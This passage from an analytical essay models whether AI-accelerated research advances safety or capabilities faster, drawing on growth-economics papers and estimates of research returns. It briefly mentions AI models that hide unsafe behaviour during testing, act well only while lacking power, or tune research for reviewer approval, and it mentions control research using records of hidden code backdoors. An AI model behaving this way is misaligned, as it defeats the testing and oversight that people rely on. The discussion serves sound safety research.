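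How reassuring those 11 days are depends on what the company does with them. If it is willing to leave the system switched off, doing so for 11 days is much easier than for three years. But if it runs the system anyway, its safety research is just as inadequate on the first day as it would have been on the slow path.

### What happens to the risk along the way

If safety at each capability level is unchanged and both fields pass through each level faster, cumulative risk may fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) make this argument about technology in general in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They assume that the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe ends or permanently ruins civilisation, depends on the current level of technology. Cumulative risk is normally calculated by adding up the hazard rate over time. They add it up over levels of technology instead, so each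 level contributes its hazard rate divided by the speed at which technology passes through it. Doubling the speed therefore halves each level's contribution.

Suppose that AI systems at some level have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in each month that people use them, and that the level lasts ten months. The chance of catastrophe at that level is then about 10 percent. If m is 10, the level lasts one month and the chance is 1 percent.

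Moving to a new level can itself be risky, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner let this hazard, the risk per unit of time, grow with the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta). If ζ is 1, each step carries the same risk at any pace, so a surge doesn't change the cumulative risk from these steps. Faster progress lowers that risk if ζ is below 1 and raises it if ζ is above 1. For example, a tenfold surge divides the risk by about 3.2 if ζ is 0.5 and multiplies it by about 3.2 if ζ is 1.5. Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat ζ as an assumption and work through the cases.

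Overall, Trammell and Aschenbrenner favour acceleration, provided that the world is on course to become ever safer. If the hazard rate never falls far enough, catastrophe is eventually certain, so acceleration can't raise its probability. In the newer version of their paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), they conclude that once any risky technology exists, the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive "and may easily be high".

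This is an argument that speeding up AI safety and capabilities research equally could be better than neutral. It applies only if everything that affects the hazard rate speeds up together, which the 2024 version calls a "perfectly balanced acceleration".

### A race between two problems

We have assumed so far that safety research accumulates gradually. If it is instead a single problem that researchers either have or haven't solved, we have to ask whether safety or capabilities researchers will finish first.

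Cotton-Barratt's model of one problem of unknown difficulty extends easily to two. Suppose capabilities researchers are trying to find a way to build a dangerous system, and safety researchers are trying to find a way to make that system safe. Each problem's difficulty lies between 1 and 1 million units of work, with every tenfold range equally likely. The two difficulties are independent.

If both fields always put in the same effort, safety research finishes first with probability one half, by symmetry. If safety has had a tenth as much effort as capabilities from the start, it finishes first only if its problem takes less than a tenth as much effort to solve.

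We can find the chance of that using a square with sides of length 6, one unit for each order of magnitude. A point's horizontal position gives the difficulty of the capabilities problem, its vertical position gives the difficulty of the safety problem, and every point is equally likely. When efforts are equal, safety is solved first at points below the diagonal, which make up half the square. If safety gets a tenth of the effort that capabilities gets, the two short sides of that triangle shrink from 6 to 5, so its share of the square is 5²/(2 × 6²), or about 35%.

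| Safety effort ÷ capabilities effort | Chance that researchers solve safety first |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 1/10 | 0.35 |
| 1/100 | 0.22 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.13 |

Multiplying both efforts equally changes none of these numbers, because the chance depends only on the two difficulties and the effort ratio. Even a field with a hundredth of the other's effort keeps nearly half of the chance it would have had with equal effort. This is because the difficulties are unknown and could differ by a factor of a million, so a hundredfold disadvantage in effort often doesn't decide the outcome.

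Safety's odds are worse if we know more about how hard the two problems are. Under Cotton-Barratt's 30 percent standard of ignorance, the difficulties must range over at least three and a third orders of magnitude. At that minimum, a tenth of the effort gives safety a 0.25 chance of winning instead of 0.35. The odds depend even more on the assumption that the two difficulties are independent. If the problems were always equally hard, the field with more effort would always win.

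The safety problem might also be harder than assumed. If the whole range of effort it might need were ten times higher, the effect would be the same as cutting safety effort to a tenth. Cotton-Barratt notes that some problems will turn out to be impossible, and safety might be one of them. A 20 percent chance of that would reduce every figure in the table by a fifth.

An equal surge in both efforts makes the race end sooner. Suppose that capabilities research has used 1,000 units of work and safety research 100, that neither has succeeded, and that each field would normally add 10 percent to its stock in the coming year. Without AI, capabilities researchers have a 1.4 percent chance of success that year and safety researchers 1.0 percent. If AI multiplies both efforts by 100 (m = 100), the chances rise to 35 percent and 26 percent. The chance that safety eventually comes first is 38 percent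 in both cases, but the surge leaves far less time to improve it.

It may also be hard to tell whether safety or capabilities research is ahead. Cotton-Barratt warns that one sub-question can account for essentially all of a problem's difficulty, so answering the others helps very little. A company could answer nine of ten questions about how to make a system safe and still have almost all of the work left.

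### When the multiplier does not cancel

The proof assumes that m is the same in both fields. If AI multiplies capabilities work by more than safety work, or if the same extra labour speeds up one field more than the other, m no longer cancels. Even a common multiplier on labour isn't enough if progress also depends on something that AI can't multiply.

Time can be such an input. In Gan's model, growing computing power and better AI models speed up capabilities research, but safety knowledge grows at a monthly rate that depends on safety's share of computing power, not the amount. Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power. It might come, for instance, from studying AI models that customers already use, and a company can't do a year of that in a month.

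In his baseline scenario, the company gains about 0.086 log-hazard units a month for 18 months, for a total of 1.55, which divides the hazard by 4.7. If the same capabilities arrived in nine months, the company would gain half as many units and divide the hazard by only 2.2. If it halved the share of computing power that goes to capabilities research, the scenario would take 22.1 months and the hazard would be divided by 6.7. If the multiplier also sped up safety learning, the hazard would still be divided by 4.7 in every case where only the pace changed.

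*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* gives a starker example. The final model in its scenario is about 57 times as dangerous as the proposed limit allows, so safety research has to halve the hazard 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if safety gets all of the computing power. If AI speeds up only capabilities research tenfold, the scenario's 18 months of development shrink to 1.8, which is too short for even one halving. If AI also speeds up safety research tenfold, each halving takes about nine days.

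A fixed input, such as months of observation or human judgement, doesn't slow safety research relative to capabilities research if it holds both back by the same factor. But if safety research needs more of that input, AI will speed it up less.

The effort ratio must also not depend on the date. Suppose that safety's share is improving. The effort ratio starts at 0.10 and rises by 0.02 each year, perhaps because universities turn out more safety researchers every summer. Without AI, the dangerous system from the earlier example arrives after ten years, when the ratio has reached 0.30, and the safety stock is 2,200 researcher-years. With m at 10 in both fields, the system arrives after one year, when the ratio has only reached 0.12, and the safety stock is 1,300. Both fields got the same multiplier, and yet safety has lost 900 researcher-years, because the years in which it would have had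 a larger share never happened before the system arrived. (If safety's share were falling year by year, acceleration would help it for the same reason.)

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an extreme example in which safeguards improve at a fixed rate over time, however fast technology advances. The hazard rate is technology multiplied by a safety factor that falls as 1/(1 + t)², where t is the time in years. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard is 2 and civilisation has about a 14 percent chance of surviving forever. If technology grows as (1 + t) to the power 1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and the chance is zero.

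Outcomes are better if safety effort responds to capabilities. In the same paper's main model, a planner gives up more consumption for safety as society gets richer, so faster technological progress also brings the extra safety sooner. Likewise, if the effort ratio in the earlier example rose by 0.02 with every 1,000 researcher-years of capabilities work instead of every year, the safety stock would be 2,200 for any value of m.

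This affects how companies and governments should word their commitments. Gan mentions OpenAI's 2023 pledge to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years. Both the amount and the period are fixed, so the commitment doesn't grow when research accelerates. He also cites a call by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. That share grows with the budget, so it keeps pace much better during a surge in research.

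Timing still matters, though, because computing power grows over time. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a company's computing power quadruples every year. If the company waits a year before starting its capabilities research, it can follow the same path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. A surge in AI labour, by contrast, brings each capability level forward to a date when the company has less computing power, and so less to spare for safety research.

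## What if ideas get harder to find faster in one field?

When AI multiplies both fields' efforts equally, safety research is as far along at each capability level as it would have been without AI, but it may still lag behind capabilities research. If safety problems get harder faster than capabilities problems, safety falls further behind at each higher capability level, and with AI we reach those levels much sooner.

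### One labour force, two equations

We can write the economists' equation for research once for each field. A_c and A_s are the levels that capabilities and safety have reached, and L_c and L_s are the labour at work in each:

dA_c/dt = L_c^λ × A_c^(1−β_c)

dA_s/dt = L_s^λ × A_s^(1−β_s)

The difficulty exponents β_c and β_s can differ, but for now both fields have the same parallel-work exponent λ. Better models do more research, so L_c rises with A_c, as steeply as we like. The two fields share the labour in a fixed effort ratio, so L_s is always σ × L_c. Dividing the second equation by the first removes both the date and L_c:

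dA_s/dA_c = σ^λ × A_s^(1−β_s) / A_c^(1−β_c)

Now move everything with A_s to the left and everything with A_c to the right, and integrate:

A_s^β_s / β_s = σ^λ × A_c^β_c / β_c + a constant.

The constant depends only on where the two fields start. (This derivation and the numbers below come from no source unless one is named.)

Suppose that λ is 1, safety gets a tenth as much labour as capabilities, and both fields start at level 1. With β_c at 1, the equation gives:

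| | Safety when capabilities reach 100 | Safety when capabilities reach 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| β_s = 0.5 | 35 | 251,000 |
| β_s = 1 | 10.9 | 1,001 |
| β_s = 2 | 4.6 | 45 |

Once both fields are well past their starting levels, the growth rate of safety relative to that of capabilities depends only on the ratio of their difficulty exponents. A hundredfold rise in capabilities then multiplies safety by 100^(β_c/β_s), which is 100 if the exponents are equal and 10 if safety's exponent is twice that of capabilities.

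Changing the effort ratio, σ, only multiplies safety by a constant factor. If β_s is 1, doubling σ eventually doubles safety at every capability level, and if β_s is 2, it multiplies safety by about 1.4. A company therefore can't make up for a bad slope by raising safety's share once. If β_s is 2, having safety at 1,001 when capabilities reach 10,000 would require a σ of about 50 from the start, which means fifty safety researchers for every capabilities researcher instead of one for every ten.

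Economists have found something similar in whole industries. In *An R&D-based model of multi-sector growth* (2006), Ngai and Samaniego found that long-run differences in productivity growth between sectors depend on only one of the parameters that describe how research produces knowledge. In *Accounting for research and productivity growth across industries* (2009), they fitted a similar model to American data and concluded that diminishing returns to research were the dominant factor in these differences.

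### The feedback loop sets the calendar

The strength of the capability feedback loop appears nowhere in the solution, because L_c cancelled. It does decide when things happen. Take both difficulty exponents as 1 and suppose that capabilities start out rising by 1 point a year:

| How research labour grows | Capabilities reach 100 after | Capabilities reach 10,000 after |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 99 years | 9,999 years |
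| With the square root of capabilities | 18 years | 198 years |
| In proportion to capabilities | 4.6 years | 9.2 years |
| With capabilities to the power 1.5 | 1.8 years | 2.0 years |

In every row, safety is at 10.9 and 1,001 when capabilities reach those levels. The last row is an example of what *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls self-sustaining acceleration, where a 1 percent rise in the level of the technology raises the speed of progress by more than 1 percent.

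If safety problems do get harder faster than capabilities problems, the same gap would open at the same capability levels with only human researchers, so AI isn't the cause. But with only human researchers, nobody alive today would see capabilities reach 10,000. A strong feedback loop can double capabilities thirteen times in two years, and a difference in difficulty that hardly matters over one doubling matters a great deal over thirteen.

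*Against racing to AGI* (2025) concludes instead that faster progress leaves less safety research done at every capability level. If companies replace their AI systems twice as quickly, each generation has half as long to do safety research before the next arrives. This argument holds if the extra speed comes from something that helps only capabilities research. If it comes from twice as much AI labour in both fields, each generation does twice as much safety research per month, and the total is unchanged. However, the paper also argues that fierce competition will draw human and AI labour out of safety, which would lower σ. If σ falls from 0.1 to 0.05 and both difficulty exponents are 1, safety at a capability level of 10,000 is 501 instead of 1,001. The case against racing is therefore stronger if it rests on racing companies neglecting safety than if it rests on their speed.

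### Equal labour is not equal speed

The loop cancels only if λ is the same in both fields. A thousandfold rise in labour makes a field 32 times as fast if its λ is 0.5 and 126 times as fast if its λ is 0.7. If λ is 0.5 for safety and 0.7 for capabilities, giving both fields a thousand times the labour reduces safety's speed relative to capabilities to a quarter of what it was.

The strength of the loop now affects safety at each capability level. Keep σ at 0.1 and both difficulty exponents at 1, and count labour in multiples of the starting capabilities workforce:

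| How research labour grows | Safety at capabilities 10,000, if λ is 0.5 in safety and 0.7 in capabilities |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 3,163 |
| In proportion to capabilities | 627 |
| With the square of capabilities | 133 |

If we swap the two exponents, more AI labour helps safety instead. Safety at the same capability level is then 1,996 if labour is constant and about 10,500 if labour grows in proportion to capabilities.

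(A low λ also has a consolation for small fields. With λ at 0.5, a tenth of the labour gives about a third of the speed, because the larger field wastes more of its labour on duplication.)

A constant λ may itself be too generous for surges this large. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that however many of today's engineers descended on a robot factory, they could not double its productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find improvements, install them, test them and then go round again. Experiments contain computations that have to wait for earlier ones, and a million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating each other's work. He therefore proposes a ceiling on how much labour a field can use at once, which better tools for dividing and recombining work can raise. (Anthropic's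 agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project, are his example of such a tool.)

Safety and capabilities research could easily have different ceilings on how much extra labour they can absorb. Suppose λ is 0.7 in both fields and labour rises a thousandfold in each, but safety research can absorb only a hundredfold rise. Capabilities research then goes 126 times as fast and safety research 25 times as fast. Any safety labour beyond the ceiling is better used to raise the ceiling than to do more of the usual safety research.

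### Long chains and separable tasks

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in 2013 that safety has the worse λ. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance*, he expects safe AI to need more mathematics and more insights that build on one another, whereas people can build an unsafe AI by combining many pieces. Extra researchers would then help the builders of unsafe AI more.

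Nate Soares gives a numerical example of a similar idea in *A note about differential technological development*. He imagines that aligning an advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can do 900 of them in parallel, in separate five-year chunks. The other 100 consist of four chunks that take 25 years each, however many people work on them. If such an AI is 26 years away, a project that completes all 900 parallel person-years but brings the AI two years closer makes success impossible, because it leaves only 24 years for the 25-year chunks. Soares places in the long chunks research that needs a theory of minds, or just the right concepts for thinking about them. Observing how current models behave is closer to the parallel kind.

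Soares's example gives no matching figure for capabilities, as a commenter noticed. If building the AI also took a chain of 25-year steps, the length of the steps wouldn't particularly disadvantage safety. The commenter guessed that Soares thinks capabilities research has few such steps left, and most of the argument depends on that assumption.

Katja Grace, replying to Yudkowsky in *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, thinks he has the effect of growth backwards. If workers become more productive without becoming more numerous, one person can do in sequence what several people used to do in parallel. This makes research less parallel, which helps the field that depends on long sequences of steps.

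AI labour can grow through more copies or through researchers who think faster or better. A thousand copies of today's AI researcher would leave Soares's 25-year chunks at 25 years, while a single researcher who thought ten times as fast and just as well would finish one in two and a half years. Trammell expects AI researchers to become more intelligent as well as more numerous. How much long chains of reasoning hurt safety research therefore depends on how much of the growth in AI labour comes from extra copies. It also depends on how much of each chain is thinking, since a researcher who thinks ten times as fast still has to wait for a training run to end.

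A lot of safety work can be done in parallel. Chen and colleagues had AI agents work on ten alignment failures, and the agents could start on any of them without first solving another. They warn that their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, by Jan Wehner, leaves parallel work out of its forecast, but a commenter mentions a safety task that suits large numbers of mediocre workers. Researchers who study how to contain an untrustworthy AI need many records of attackers hiding back doors in code, and these records are useful even if the attacks would fool only amateurs. Many mediocre ideas for improving a model's basic training are much less useful.

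Computing power also matters, because if experiments have to wait for chips, adding researchers mostly makes the wait longer. Wehner rated five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research from 1 to 10, with higher scores for areas less limited by computing power. Safety averages about 8 and capabilities about 4.5. The scores are rough judgements blended with ratings from three chatbots, but they give safety the advantage.

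On the other side, Africa (2026) argues in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that the bottleneck in alignment research is turning a vague worry into a precise question and judging whether the question captures the worry, not carrying out experiments. In March 2026 he doubted that AI would replace human judgement at this within 18 months. If he is right, even a thousand extra experimenters would have to wait for the same few people to decide what to test.

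Extra safety work may also add less protection if it shares the weaknesses of existing work. Three safeguards that each fail in a tenth of cases will all fail together in one case in a thousand if their failures are independent, but in one case in ten if they share the same weaknesses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) finds that training a model on human feedback, AI feedback or a weaker model's judgements can fail in almost all the same ways. Representation engineering, which works on a model's internal activity, has different weaknesses. Ten teams working on variations of the first three methods would therefore add less protection than one team working on a method with different weaknesses.

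Mistakes also slow safety research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI agents optimise their research for human approval more than people do, so the errors that remain are those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Capabilities researchers make mistakes too, but test scores usually show when a training method doesn't work.

λ therefore probably varies within safety research. It's high for testing models and repairing known failures, and low for working out what to test and what would count as a repair. A surge of AI labour would produce a lot of the first kind of work. The balance between the two kinds can change, though. One commenter on Soares's note observed that engineering parallelizes well, citing rapid technological progress in wartime. The reply was that alignment isn't yet a well-specified engineering problem, but that once somebody finds the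 right framework, an enormous number of engineers could work on it at once.

### Whose problems harden faster?

The best reason to expect a low β in safety is that the field is young. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay made this point in 2013, contrasting semiconductor research, which was "saturated with money", with safety research, which was not. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists easy gains that capabilities research has already used up, such as removing duplicated text from training data and balancing model size and data. Safety researchers have left some basic work undone. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a small pilot study in which none of the ten alignment papers checked cited an independent check of its main claim.

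A young field's advantage is temporary, however, and a surge in research uses it up quickly. In the earlier example, safety has 100 researchers and capabilities has 4,000 researcher-years of past work. If AI multiplied the safety researchers' work by 100, they would do as much research in under five months as the capabilities field has done in its whole history. By then, any easy problems left because nobody had got round to them would be gone.

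Capabilities research might also get harder faster because its success makes experiments slower. In a discussion under Wehner's forecast, a commenter points out that once an AI can do most tasks that take a week, the obvious way to measure an improvement is to give it even longer tasks, which take a long time to produce results. Researchers then need a quicker test or a proxy. This doesn't affect work on efficiency, which holds the model's abilities constant, and basic training already has a good proxy in how well a model predicts text. Safety research has a similar problem. The natural way to test whether an AI behaves well only while it lacks power would be to give it power and wait, but nobody can responsibly do that, so safety researchers have always relied on quicker proxies.

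The main reason to expect a high β in safety is that safety research has to prove a negative. Navaie contrasts showing what a system can do with showing what it can't be made to do, including in the worst case and when someone is trying to cause a failure. It takes about 300 tests without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than 1 percent of the time, and about 3,000 to show that it fails less than 0.1 percent of the time. If we measure safety by how rare we can show failures to be, ten times the safety takes ten times the tests, which is a β of 1. That isn't especially bad, but Navaie also raises the worse problem that an advanced model may hide unsafe behaviour during testing, in which case a clean record of any length could be misleading.

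This difficulty comes from the model's abilities, not from how much safety research people have done, so β_s doesn't capture it. Old problems can also return in new models. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether their repairs survive extensive further training on other tasks, and they note that researchers have to adjust their benchmarks to each model as tasks become too easy.

More capable models can also help. A commenter on Soares's note gives the example of image recognition, where people can't interpret the features inside a small network trained on handwritten digits but can mostly interpret those in a much larger network trained on photographs.

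We can add both effects to the model by multiplying the speed of safety research by A_c^γ (gamma). A positive γ means that better models make safety research easier beyond supplying labour for it, and a negative γ means that they make it harder. The long-run slope then becomes (β_c + γ)/β_s. With λ and both difficulty exponents at 1 and σ at 0.1:

| | Safety when capabilities reach 100 | Safety when capabilities reach 10,000 |
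|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.5 | 68 | 66,700 |
| γ = 0 | 10.9 | 1,001 |
| γ = −0.5 | 2.8 | 21 |

A γ of −0.5 is slightly worse for safety than doubling safety's difficulty exponent. If γ is below −1, safety stops improving at a fixed level however far capabilities advance, because each new generation of models creates problems faster than its labour solves them.

*Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics* (2020) models such links across many technologies. In its model, extra research effort in one technology also speeds up the technologies that draw on its knowledge, and they can speed up the first in turn. Safety could feed back into capabilities in this way. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), alignment difficulties may hold back capabilities directly, since companies can't make good use of uncontrollable systems for automated research. Capabilities research would then slow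 whenever safety fell too far behind, at least for failures that the company notices.

### How much safety each capability level requires

The difficulty exponent depends on how we measure progress, so we can't conclude from the exponent alone that a β_s of 2 is worse for safety than a β_s of 1. Tadepalli points out that the level of a technology has no natural units, so data can determine exponents like β only up to a common scale. If we square the measure of safety, the 4.6 and 45 in the first table become about 21 and 2,001, and β_s falls from 2 to 1, even though the research hasn't changed. Saying that safety's problems get harder faster therefore means little unless we also specify how much safety, on the same scale, each capability level needs.

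Suppose the safety a system needs grows as A_c^ρ (rho), and use the original scale with β_s at 2. If ρ is one quarter and the requirement starts at 1, systems at capability levels 100 and 10,000 need safety of 3.2 and 10. Safety research reaches 4.6 and 45, so it stays ahead by a growing margin. If systems instead need safety equal to 5 percent of their capability level, the requirements are 5 and 500. Safety research then falls slightly short at the first level and reaches less than a tenth of the requirement at the second.

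With equal λ and no γ, safety keeps up in the long run if ρ × β_s is less than β_c, and falls behind if it is more. Squaring the safety measure doubles ρ and halves β_s, so their product stays the same and the result no longer depends on the units. When λ is 1, the condition for keeping up means that the total safety research needed to make a system safe grows more slowly, from one capability level to the next, than the total capabilities research needed to build it.

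Published models all make some assumption of this kind. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a company at full speed gives half of its computing power to capabilities research and 5 percent to safety, a ratio of 0.1, as in the examples here. The requirement comes from the danger assigned to each capability level. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, builds the requirement into the unit of measurement. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, he compares the capability frontier with a "safety range", the capabilities that people can handle safely. Either the range has to grow fast enough or somebody has to hold the frontier back.

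Nobody knows the value of ρ. It would be close to zero if one alignment method worked for every future system. Navaie's principle that evidence should become stricter as the possible harm grows implies a positive ρ, since more capable systems can do more damage. *From AGI to ASI* lists as an open question whether superhuman AIs will be easier or harder to align, so even the sign of ρ is uncertain.

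## What has been measured about returns in each field?

We would have to measure both fields to know which one's problems get harder faster. Economists and AI forecasters have made several estimates for capabilities research, but nobody appears to have published one for safety research.

Most estimates for capabilities are of r, the ratio λ/β, which is roughly how many times a technology doubles each time research effort doubles.

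### The economy as a whole

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* reports that research effort is rising substantially and research productivity is falling sharply across a range of industries, products and firms. Erdil and colleagues, who re-analysed the paper's data for the American economy, give its central estimate of r as about 0.32, which means research effort has to grow almost ninefold to double productivity. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity grew by 1.41 percent a year while research effort grew by 5.15 percent a year. Research effort is measured indirectly, as national investment in intellectual property divided by the average earnings of men with at least four years of higher education.

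Erdil and colleagues fitted the same data with a model that allows for random ups and downs, and got an r of about 0.25. However, they couldn't rule out that research effort has no effect on productivity, because a result like theirs would occur about 13 percent of the time even if it had none. Productivity and effort both grew so steadily that the correlation between them is 0.974. As a result, 67 years of data give about as much information about λ and β separately as three independent years would.

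We can therefore use the estimate of r if we already believe that research drives productivity. But λ, which matters most in a sudden surge, remains almost unknown. Its best-fit value is 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82.

### Better returns in software

Software seems to have much better returns than the economy as a whole. The best data come from the chess engine Stockfish. Erdil and colleagues measured output by converting the rise in its playing strength between 2013 and 2024 into savings of computing power, and measured effort by counting the tests its developers ran each day. They found an r of 0.83 and fairly good evidence that effort matters (p = 0.004). Dividing the growth rate of efficiency, 55 percent a year, by that of effort, 23 percent, would have given an r of 2.4, almost three times as high. Even in these data, cause and effect could be reversed, because developers may run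 more tests when the engine looks easy to improve.

For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only the average time efficiency took to double. They measured effort by the number of people publishing papers on the subject, started with a very wide range of possible values for r, and narrowed it with that one data point.

| | Period | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
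| Stockfish | 2013–2024 | 0.83 | about 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers | 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

(The interval for Stockfish is a rough conversion of its standard error, which is 0.15.)

Estimates of λ alone are much more uncertain. In computer vision, the interval runs from 0.29 to 6.0. At 0.29, a thousandfold increase in labour would make research only about seven times as fast.

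### Why an r of 1 matters

Suppose that AI systems do all the research and the supply of chips stops growing. Software that is twice as efficient then lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling of efficiency arrives sooner than the last one did if it takes less than twice as much work, which happens when r is above 1. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, give examples in which the first doubling takes a month. With an r of 0.7, the next three take 41, 55 and 74 days. With an r of 3, they take 19, 12 and under 8 days.

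Eth and Davidson start from Epoch AI's estimates, by Erdil and colleagues, and add a rough one for algorithms in general. The median algorithm improved by 28 percent a year on large problems, while the supply of American programmers grew by about 7 percent a year, which gives an r of 4. Eth and Davidson argue that all these estimates miss some progress, because better prompting and fine-tuning multiply the gains from better training, and because some improvements give models new abilities instead of reducing the compute needed for existing ones. Each omission might double r, and their best guess for r is 1 to 4.

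However, the historical data come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so new chips may have made possible some of the discoveries credited to researchers. Eth and Davidson lower their guess for r to between 0.5 and 2 if the supply of chips is fixed. (Davidson's earlier estimate for AI chips themselves was about 5, so there is precedent for an r well above 1.) These adjustments are judgements, and a factor of two could easily move r from one side of 1 to the other.

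Later work hasn't settled the question. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and the range again includes values above and below 1. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models the speed-up in more detail, but acknowledges that it draws heavily on the same set of Epoch AI estimates as Eth and Davidson do. Agreement between those two reports would therefore not be independent confirmation.

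### Is the feedback loop already sustaining itself?

Eth and Davidson ask what would happen after AI has taken over all the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors published in September 2026, asks how strong the capability feedback loop is now. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' scores on many benchmarks into one number. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

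- the return to research, meaning the percentage by which algorithms eventually become more efficient when research effort rises by 1 percent;
- the proportional rise in research effort when models gain one point on the index;
- the number of points that models gain from a given proportional rise in algorithmic efficiency.

Cunningham and his co-authors set the first at 1, because algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research effort has also roughly tripled. They set the third at 6.5, because multiplying training compute by 2.7 raised the index by about 6.5 points across past models, and they assume that more efficient algorithms have the same effect as more compute. The second must then be at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

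Suppose a new model scores one point higher than the old one. If it raises research effort by 15 percent, algorithms eventually become about 15 percent more efficient, which adds roughly one more point. If it raises effort by more than 15 percent, each round of improvement is larger than the last, and progress accelerates even without more people or chips.

Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its first coding agent. At that time, studies hadn't conclusively shown that AI made engineers faster at all. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported working about four times as fast with its models. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a gain of about tenfold over the same 16 points.

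Cunningham and his co-authors warn that fourfold is very likely an overestimate, and that research effort rises by less than engineers' productivity because it also depends on computing power for experiments. Both would put the true figure further below the threshold. But the figure is an average since early 2025, and the gain from each extra point is probably rising. They therefore conclude that progress isn't sustaining its own acceleration now, but could in the near future.

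The threshold itself is uncertain too. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from well under threefold to tenfold a year. If we put tenfold into the calculation and leave everything else the same, the return to research rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent, which the 9 percent estimate would already exceed. If instead research effort has been growing tenfold a year, the threshold rises to about 32 percent. The second possibility isn't far-fetched, as OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. (These two thresholds are the reference's own arithmetic.)

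The paper cites more direct evidence from an experiment in which an AI agent tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agent found cheap improvements at first, but hardly any more once it had spent a few thousand dollars. Human contributors to the same project needed about $2,500 for each 1 percent of extra speed, but their returns diminished much more slowly. The agent's results come from a single run, but if they are typical, estimates of r from human research could be far too high for AI labour.

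In a short note for METR, a research organisation that measures AI systems' abilities, two of the paper's authors describe the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

### Half of a comparison

The difference between 9 and 15 percent greatly affects when dangerous systems arrive, but it doesn't determine how far safety research will have progressed by then. If the multipliers and λ are the same in both fields, safety's progress by that point depends on the two difficulty exponents and not on the strength of the loop. The estimates of r provide evidence about only one of those exponents.

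That settles little, even if safety's r is known exactly. Suppose that λ is 1 in both fields, safety has an r of 1, and both fields are well past their starting levels. If capabilities research has an r of 2.42, the top of the interval for computer vision, safety rises about sevenfold while capabilities rise a hundredfold. If it has an r of 0.82, the bottom of the interval, safety rises about 270-fold for the same rise in capabilities. A high r in capabilities is bad for safety because each new level of capabilities takes less research to reach, so safety researchers also do less work before it is reached.

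### Why safety has no returns curve

Safety research as a whole has no measure like the efficiency gains that capabilities researchers track from year to year. Safety researchers could track particular failures, but the estimated returns would depend on which failure they chose. Suppose one failure becomes half as common every year and another takes four years to halve, while the number of safety researchers grows by 21 percent a year. Dividing each failure's continuous rate of decline by the continuous growth rate of researchers gives an r of 3.6 for the first and 0.9 for the second.

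A regression could also attribute gains in benchmark scores to safety research when they come from more capable models. Capabilities data have the same problem, since gains from more computing power could be attributed to research, but economists can at least measure computing power and try to control for it.

The field's short history makes this worse, because only about 15 years of useful staff numbers exist and they rise fairly smoothly. If safety progress followed staff numbers as closely as American productivity followed research effort, those 15 years would contain less than one independent year's worth of information about λ and β separately. Experiments in which AI agents repair known alignment failures avoid some of these difficulties, because the experimenters know exactly how much effort went in. However, these experiments measure only the returns to fixing those failures.

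Without data on safety research, one could borrow a value of r from another field. The square-root law that Wagner-Döbler found in young disciplines would give an r of 0.5, while the software estimates would suggest an r nearer 1 or 1.5. Safety research is young and mostly about software, so it's unclear which comparison is better. The choice matters because a hundredfold increase in the effort stock would multiply safety by 10 if r is 0.5 and by 1,000 if r is 1.5.

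Surveying research managers might be a cheaper way to learn what limits progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes asking them how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The managers of safety teams could answer the same questions. Their answers would be guesses about their own projects, but would at least give a first indication of whether too few researchers or too little computing power holds back safety research.

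### How large are the two fields?

The number of people working on AI safety is easier to measure than their progress. A public tally from 2025 lists 68 active organisations that do technical AI safety research, with about 620 full-time staff, compared with an estimate of about 300 for 2022. Roughly another 500 people work on AI policy, governance and advocacy. A curve fitted to the years since 2010 shows technical staff growing by 21 percent a year, while the rise from about 300 to about 600 in the last three years works out at 26 percent a year.

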